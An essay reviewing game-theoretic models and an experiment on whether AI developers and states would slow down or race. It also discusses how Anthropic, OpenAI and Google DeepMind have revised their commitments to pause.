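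Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is large enough that the smaller costs and earnings along the way don't matter. Two safe developers share the prize, and we can set the payoff to each at 1. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each gets 1.5(1 − *q*). An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets 3(1 − *q*), while the safe one gets nothing. Everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when *q* is above one-third. But safety tends to spread only if a safe developer would get more in total than an unsafe one from racing one developer of each kind. That requires 1 to exceed 4.5(1 − *q*), or *q* to be above 78%. Between one-third and 78%, imitation leads nearly everyone to be unsafe, even though they would all do better by being safe.

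Han and colleagues then add developers who work safely but slow down an unsafe rival, for example by refusing to share or collaborate. Doing so also slows the punisher. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both sides, an unsafe developer gains nothing from meeting a punisher. Safety then spreads whenever 1 exceeds 1.5(1 − *q*), which means whenever *q* is above one-third. Weaker punishment closes only part of the gap. It works best when it slows the rival much more than the punisher, but it can help even if it slows both equally. Rewarding safe developers helps only when the recipient gains more than the giver gives up.

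Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help in this model. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the opening round, and matching its speed afterwards isn't enough to catch up.

Refusal rarely stops a rival completely, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon replaced it in about seven months. The easier the refuser is to replace, the less its refusal slows anyone or works as punishment. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer who took the risk, so racing counts as good for everyone when *q* is low. That would not be true if the disaster killed bystanders.

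*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that doesn't sign can take risks openly without a penalty, but it gains no advantage over the developers who punish cheats, because they also stop being careful when a rival won't sign.

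The results depend on the level of risk and how much punishing a cheat slows the punisher. When the risk is low, developers who refuse to sign and take risks openly come to dominate. In the lower part of the range where safety needs help, those who sign, keep their word and punish cheats take over. At higher risks, developers are safe without any agreement. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some who sign and cheat survive. The model therefore supports safety agreements whose members can detect a breach and punish it without slowing themselves much. It is less reassuring about how members would treat outsiders, since in a real race they would respond by dropping their own precautions.

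In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address speed. Even a company that meant to ignore the accord would have had little reason not to sign it.

### What one company can promise

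Companies may also make promises they later find they can't keep. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1%, and to reach every stage of development no more than 12 months late so that a rival can't overtake it. Whether it can do both depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows.

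In Gan's illustration, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety work, so the developer has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety, so the safety work takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the promise allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the safety work alone will take more than 30 months, and the developer will have to break one of its promises. The developer also needs time to build the model, so the minimum productivity is higher than this, by up to about a fifth. At that higher level, doing the safety research before resuming development would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

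Even when a company can keep its promise, doing so may not be in its interest. Gan's paper on prizes models three companies racing for commercial leadership, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the chance falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%. One company's restraint therefore achieves only about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

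A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace wouldn't last in this model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the accumulated risk by only 0.25 percentage points, while a company competing for the prize would need a reduction of 8.3 points to make the delay worthwhile. The figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, but with a starting 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing company would still require about seven times the risk reduction that the common rule requires.

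### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers the best record of what happens to such a promise over time. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its safety measures fell behind what their capabilities required. A footnote on classifying models added that it wasn't acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models" did. In October 2024, the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024).

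Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains a promise to delay only in certain situations involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

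| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed to match them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
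| Anthropic has only a narrow lead, and at least one competitor is careless | None, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the most likely case. With Anthropic and OpenAI so close in late 2026, a clear lead is unlikely, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the others. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about its rivals, which raises Irving's problem of how to act when the evidence is ambiguous. Its promise to delay is therefore firmest in the situations where it would lose least by delaying.

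Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that it might not adopt the framework's measures unless others did. The requirement to announce a change at least gives OpenAI some reason not to use its clause lightly.

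### Can revising a promise be honest?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that the company gave the impression of a firmer promise. A commenter on the post objected that it would be odd to read an early promise to delay "if needed" as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

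Karnofsky mainly argues that the promise was badly designed. The next safety levels seemed to require protecting models against theft by governments, which might have meant pausing for years. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Declaring that a model had reached them could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

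This is a good objection to letting a company judge its own case, because the more the company will lose by finding a danger, the stronger its reason not to find one. But Anthropic could also have dealt with this by letting an outside body decide when the promise applied. The new policy lets outside reviewers criticise Anthropic's risk reports in public but gives them no power to order a pause.

Changed circumstances are a weaker defense of the revision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic had already considered dangerous rivals in 2023, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known. He mostly presents the revision as correcting a mistake, which is more convincing. If he is also right that no frontier company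 would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, leaving the old promise in place would have misled people.

Anthropic announced the change openly, before the promise had required a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis that was at first rather negative about the update, stresses that the company didn't lower any of its existing protections. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent other companies a worse message. These points make a good case that the revision was honest.

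Even an honest revision can make later promises less believable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because the old policy changed how the company behaved. Karnofsky credits it with much stronger protection against people seeking help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic could achieve that goal without stopping AI development, and it would have been embarrassed to fail. A founder or rival can reasonably trust the company to keep promises of that kind, but expect it to revise a much more demanding one before having to fulfill it.

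Researchers who joined Anthropic because it promised to pause can't take back their past work if the company later weakens that promise. Its board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. A company that wants to stay free to correct mistakes could promise six months' notice before weakening any commitment to pause. That would give staff time to leave and rivals time to respond while the old promise still applied.

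## Do rivals answer restraint with restraint?

A rival that learns of a company's plan to slow down can slow down too or use the warning to get ahead. In most of the two-player games described so far, each side makes this choice only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let both sides keep reacting to each other, and study when companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

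### Two companies and a safety threshold

In their model, each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and society's readiness advance at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and this sets a safety threshold that rises over time. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company passes the threshold, both companies face the same risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both companies stop.

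A company with capability *A*ᵢ, whose rival has capability *A*ⱼ, earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ).

Here *α* measures how much a company gains from its own progress and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two companies that are level with each other race up to the threshold, then advance with it at its speed, *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. When one company is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to wait.

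Suppose the companies discount future profits at 0.10 a year, *α* − *β* is 0.06, *g* is 0.5, and the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant *λ*. The companies start level on the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If they pace, their profits grow at 0.03 a year, so pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3, to each. If they race, their profits grow at 0.06 a year until a disaster, so racing is worth 1/(0.04 + *λ*) to each. Pacing is therefore worth more to both companies when *λ* is above 0.03, which is roughly a 3% chance of disaster a year.

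That comparison shows which pattern they would choose together, but two companies that both prefer pacing can still end up racing. To find out what they would do separately, Fudenberg and Koh look for patterns that neither company could gain by departing from at any point. There are three regions:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)*α*, both patterns are stable.
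- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower cutoff in the example is also 0.03. A company that races from a level start gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it won't accept pacing that is worth less. The upper cutoff depends on *α* itself. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.04, the cutoff is 0.05, and if *α* is 0.16 and *β* is 0.10, it is 0.08.

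| Disaster rate per year | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Stable patterns, *α* = 0.10 | Stable patterns, *α* = 0.16 | Longest wait for safety to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing | Racing | None |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Either | Either | 2.1 years |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing | Either | 4.8 years |
| 0.09 | 7.7 | 14.3 | Pacing | Pacing | 6.9 years |

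In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies would knowingly race even at a yearly disaster rate just under 0.03, which adds up to about a one-in-four chance of disaster within ten years. These companies count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily. The cutoffs also rise in proportion to the value of progress. If progress were worth five times as much, and companies discounted the future heavily enough to keep the sums finite, they would race at a disaster rate of up to 0.15, or about a one-in-seven chance every year.

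The last column of the table shows how long two level companies that had already passed the threshold would wait for safety work to catch up. They earn less while they wait, and they remain in danger. With a disaster rate of 0.04, they would pause if the work needed two years but race if it needed three. Companies that would have paced if they had started in time may therefore race once they are too far ahead of safety work.

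When safety research is faster, companies give up less by holding back. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.03 to 0.012. But if the danger grows gradually above the threshold instead of jumping, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

### Slowing down alone

When both patterns are stable, neither company can bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. The danger depends on the more capable company, so if two companies are level and one pauses while the other races, the danger stays the same and the one that paused falls behind. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so this is roughly their position.

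A leader can remove the danger for a while by keeping to the threshold as its rival catches up. For each unit of time it does this, it gives up 1 − *g* of capability, which lowers its future profits by a fraction (1 − *g*)*α*, and it avoids a risk of *λ*. Above the upper cutoff, this is worthwhile even if the rival never slows down, so a company with a clear lead may gain by holding back alone, at least until it loses the lead.

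A company that falls behind has some protection too, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster. Once the rival is in front, it may slow down for its own sake. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive an upper limit on the risk in any equilibrium. The argument assumes that the rival understands the danger, so it doesn't apply to a developer who thinks the risk is tiny.

Companies that remember each other's past choices can also use threats. Suppose both pace as long as neither has ever raced, and both race forever once either does. If the disaster rate is never above the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing whenever each company does at least as well when both pace as when both race. The threat is credible because a company that expects its rival to race forever does best by racing too. Irving's provisional pause relies on a milder version of this threat.

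Racing forever is a severe response to a breach, though. Both companies would be better off forgiving the breach and going back to pacing, but if each expects forgiveness, a short sprint becomes tempting. A false alarm could also start a permanent race. Companies that learn to cooperate won't necessarily choose the safest plan. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a company's own progress is valuable enough, both companies can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

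### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only at deployment. A company can then speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before rivals react. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which companies can sustain pacing in the example.

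| Disaster rate per year | *α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.04 | *α* = 0.16, *β* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 18 months | 7 months |
| 0.04 | 9.3 years | 3.0 years |

If pacing is only slightly better than racing, a few months of secrecy are enough to stop companies from pacing, especially when each company's progress hurts the other more. Secrecy doesn't matter above the upper cutoff, because companies would pace anyway, and openness doesn't help below the lower cutoff.

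Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag, which gives a company a selfish reason to accept them. But to shorten it, the evaluators would have to let rivals know fairly promptly how fast the company was going, not just report whether a model is dangerous.

Knowing more about rivals can make a race less safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety levels once, and knowing one another's capabilities can make them cut corners to win a close race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the knowledge helps because a company can still respond. It may be wise to let rivals verify that a company has slowed down while telling them less about exactly how capable its models are.

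### An AI race in the laboratory

Companies may not reason as carefully as economists assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment, each playing a company competing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 point each that round if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players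 who tied split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows how often people chose unsafe development from the second round onwards, and what two consistent players could expect to earn in a game of average length.

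| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

People chose unsafe development more than half the time even at the highest risk, where two reckless players could expect to lose nearly nine-tenths of what two careful players would earn. This is partly because of the prize. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes one unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole 100 points with only a 10% chance of a setback, which raises their expected score from 59 points to about 99. Each player therefore has a strong reason to get slightly ahead, and the other then has a reason to catch up.

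Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of their willingness to gamble would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People did choose unsafe development more often at 10%, but the researchers added that condition after seeing the first results.

The rival's last move mattered much more. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development more than doubled after the rival had done so, which is enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. Players were also more likely to choose safe development after a rival had, so they did answer restraint with some restraint. A second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being generally more prone to unsafe play than others, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

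The evidence for the finding in the title, about falling behind, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe development. The association was barely significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, it disappeared or reversed. All the results about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their original predictions had failed.

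A game for a £2 prize can't show how often a company would cut corners. Companies have boards, lawyers and customers, and they can talk to one another, while these players couldn't make promises. The setback also hit only the winner, so players didn't have to fear a rival's carelessness as they would if it could cause extinction. That probably made restraint harder in the game than among companies that believed they shared the danger.

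The experiment can still test ideas about people in general, such as whether seeing what a rival does is enough to produce restraint and whether warning people about a larger risk makes them careful. Most choices were unsafe even though players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. The game is worth repeating with a shared disaster and a chance to make agreements, since advocates of pacing hope to create those conditions.

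### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan's model of three companies competing for commercial leadership also shows that when one slows down, the other two slow down too, but by less. At first, all three use half their computing power for research to make models more capable. If one cuts this share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. If it cuts its share to 10%, they cut theirs only to 46%.

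Rivals might speed up in response. When one company slows a little, each of the others becomes more likely to win. A company that was already a strong contender then gains proportionally less from a further lead, but one that had only a small chance in a crowded race may become a serious contender and have more reason to go faster. With two companies, Gan finds that a rival always responds to a small slowdown by slowing too. With three, this happens only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Agreements to slow down may therefore be easier to start between two close leaders than among a larger group.

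Gan also breaks down the 8.3-point reduction in risk that a racing company requires before it accepts another month of delay. Waiting for profits accounts for 0.25 points, which is all that companies would require under a common rule. Another 0.5 comes from each company counting only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the prize. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the prize, the ignored danger or both.

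| Why companies go faster than a common rule allows | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and danger to the others that they ignore | 50% | 75% |
| Only the danger they ignore | 0.33% | 12% |
| Only the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%, because each reason makes the other stronger. The average, 65%, falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research, which partly guarantees that the prize will look important. The breakdown is therefore better evidence that both reasons matter than that either is the main one.

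Both would disappear if every company published its capability research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company's work would move all of them forward together, so each would have to take the whole danger into account. In the model, this slows companies to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan considers only the danger of AI escaping human control, so the model also leaves out misuse of the published methods.

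In Gan's model, each company chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so it can't threaten to speed up if another cheats, as companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. This is largely why voluntary pledges fail in Gan's model. Real companies can make that threat, but they may not notice the cheating in time.

### Whether countries would pause

Countries have more power than companies to enforce a pause at home, and may have more to fear from losing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to get it receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one-half, of being first. If either accelerates,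 the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

When both countries are going at the normal pace, one that speeds up gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. If it is less than *c*, mutual restraint is also stable. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, the gain is 2, so mutual restraint is stable only if *c*, the harm to each country from the danger, is more than 2.

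In this model, a country never benefits from holding back alone. Once a rival has accelerated, the cost *c* is the same whether or not the other country also accelerates, so holding back only gives up the chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger, which would change the game.

They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is only 1, so that a single round would lead to a race. Before AGI, each country earns 1 in a round of mutual restraint and 0.5 in a round when both race. A country that races while the other holds back earns 1.5 in that round. If both threaten to race forever after a breach, restraint is worthwhile only while the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one-half. As AGI gets closer, the expected future rewards of restraint shrink,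 so the threat stops working when the danger is greatest. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem because the race in their model has no end point.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two states choosing between racing and pausing. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses develops more slowly but runs no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so *W* is the advantage of winning. A loss of control harms each state by *C*, which can be much more than 1.

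For two equally capable states, the appendix gives two conditions. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*b*))/0.3 − 1,

and will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*b* − 1)/0.3 − 1,

where *b* is 0.15/*σ*, and *σ* is larger when the technology is more uncertain and a small advantage is less likely to decide the race.

| Conditions | Pauses if the rival does | Pauses whatever the rival does |
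|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7), *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, states that think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good can settle into either a mutual pause or a race, depending on whether they trust each other. If they think it would be ten times as bad, they pause even without trust. A government that took extinction seriously could easily put *C* above 10, so the model is a good answer to the claim that self-interest always favours racing.

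A lead may make a state more willing to pause and its rival less willing to follow. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 it would lose by pausing. In the winner-takes-all case with *σ* at 0.1, the leader will pause whatever its rival does if *C* is above 1.4, but the rival will join it only if *C* is above 3.6. Between those values, the rival sprints because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of winning.

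In the model, a state that "pauses" can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. Pausing in this sense is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, and the model assumes that enough care would remove the danger completely. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and summits since 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control. These show growing concern, but not what a government would give up to avoid the danger.

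The size of the prize is also disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that people who want their country to race usually assume that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that others are racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and argue that a country can influence whether its rivals race. They add that a state which expects to be dominated has a reason to go to war before it loses. A larger prize can therefore make racing more dangerous as well as more tempting. In 2025 they didn't think the world was in a race to AGI yet, but that view is harder to defend now that the companies' own leaders are asking for ways to slow down.

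### Whether a pause can be undone

These models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what happens after somebody slows down.

| Model | Who a disaster hurts | Can a player respond to a rival later? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both companies | Yes, at any moment, though secrecy can delay it |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Only the winner | Yes, in the next round |
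| Gan | Every company | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries | Only in the repeated version, and only until AGI arrives |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both countries | No |

Fudenberg and Koh's model makes restarting especially easy, because a company keeps all its capability during a pause and can return to full speed immediately. A real company might lose staff and investors while it waited.

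Suppose instead that one of the two level companies in their example stops for good, with *α* at 0.10, *β* at 0.04 and a disaster rate of 0.04. Its rival races, because racing is worth 25 and keeping to the safety threshold is now worth 20. The company that stopped gets 5.6, compared with 12.5 if both had raced, and the danger is no lower. If the disaster rate were 0.06, the rival would do better to keep to the threshold, and the permanent stop would leave both companies safe. But a rival that rates the danger that highly would also have paced alongside a company that could still restart.

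This favours a pause that the company can end, as Irving proposes, over shutting the company down, at least for influencing a rival that cares only about profit. But the ability to restart worries a rival deciding whether to join a longer halt, because the other side could resume in secret. If both sides give up the means to restart quickly, for example by phasing out the chips that can train frontier models, neither has to rely on a threat. They would have to do this together and in stages, since whichever side gave up its chips first would be in the position of the company that stopped for good.
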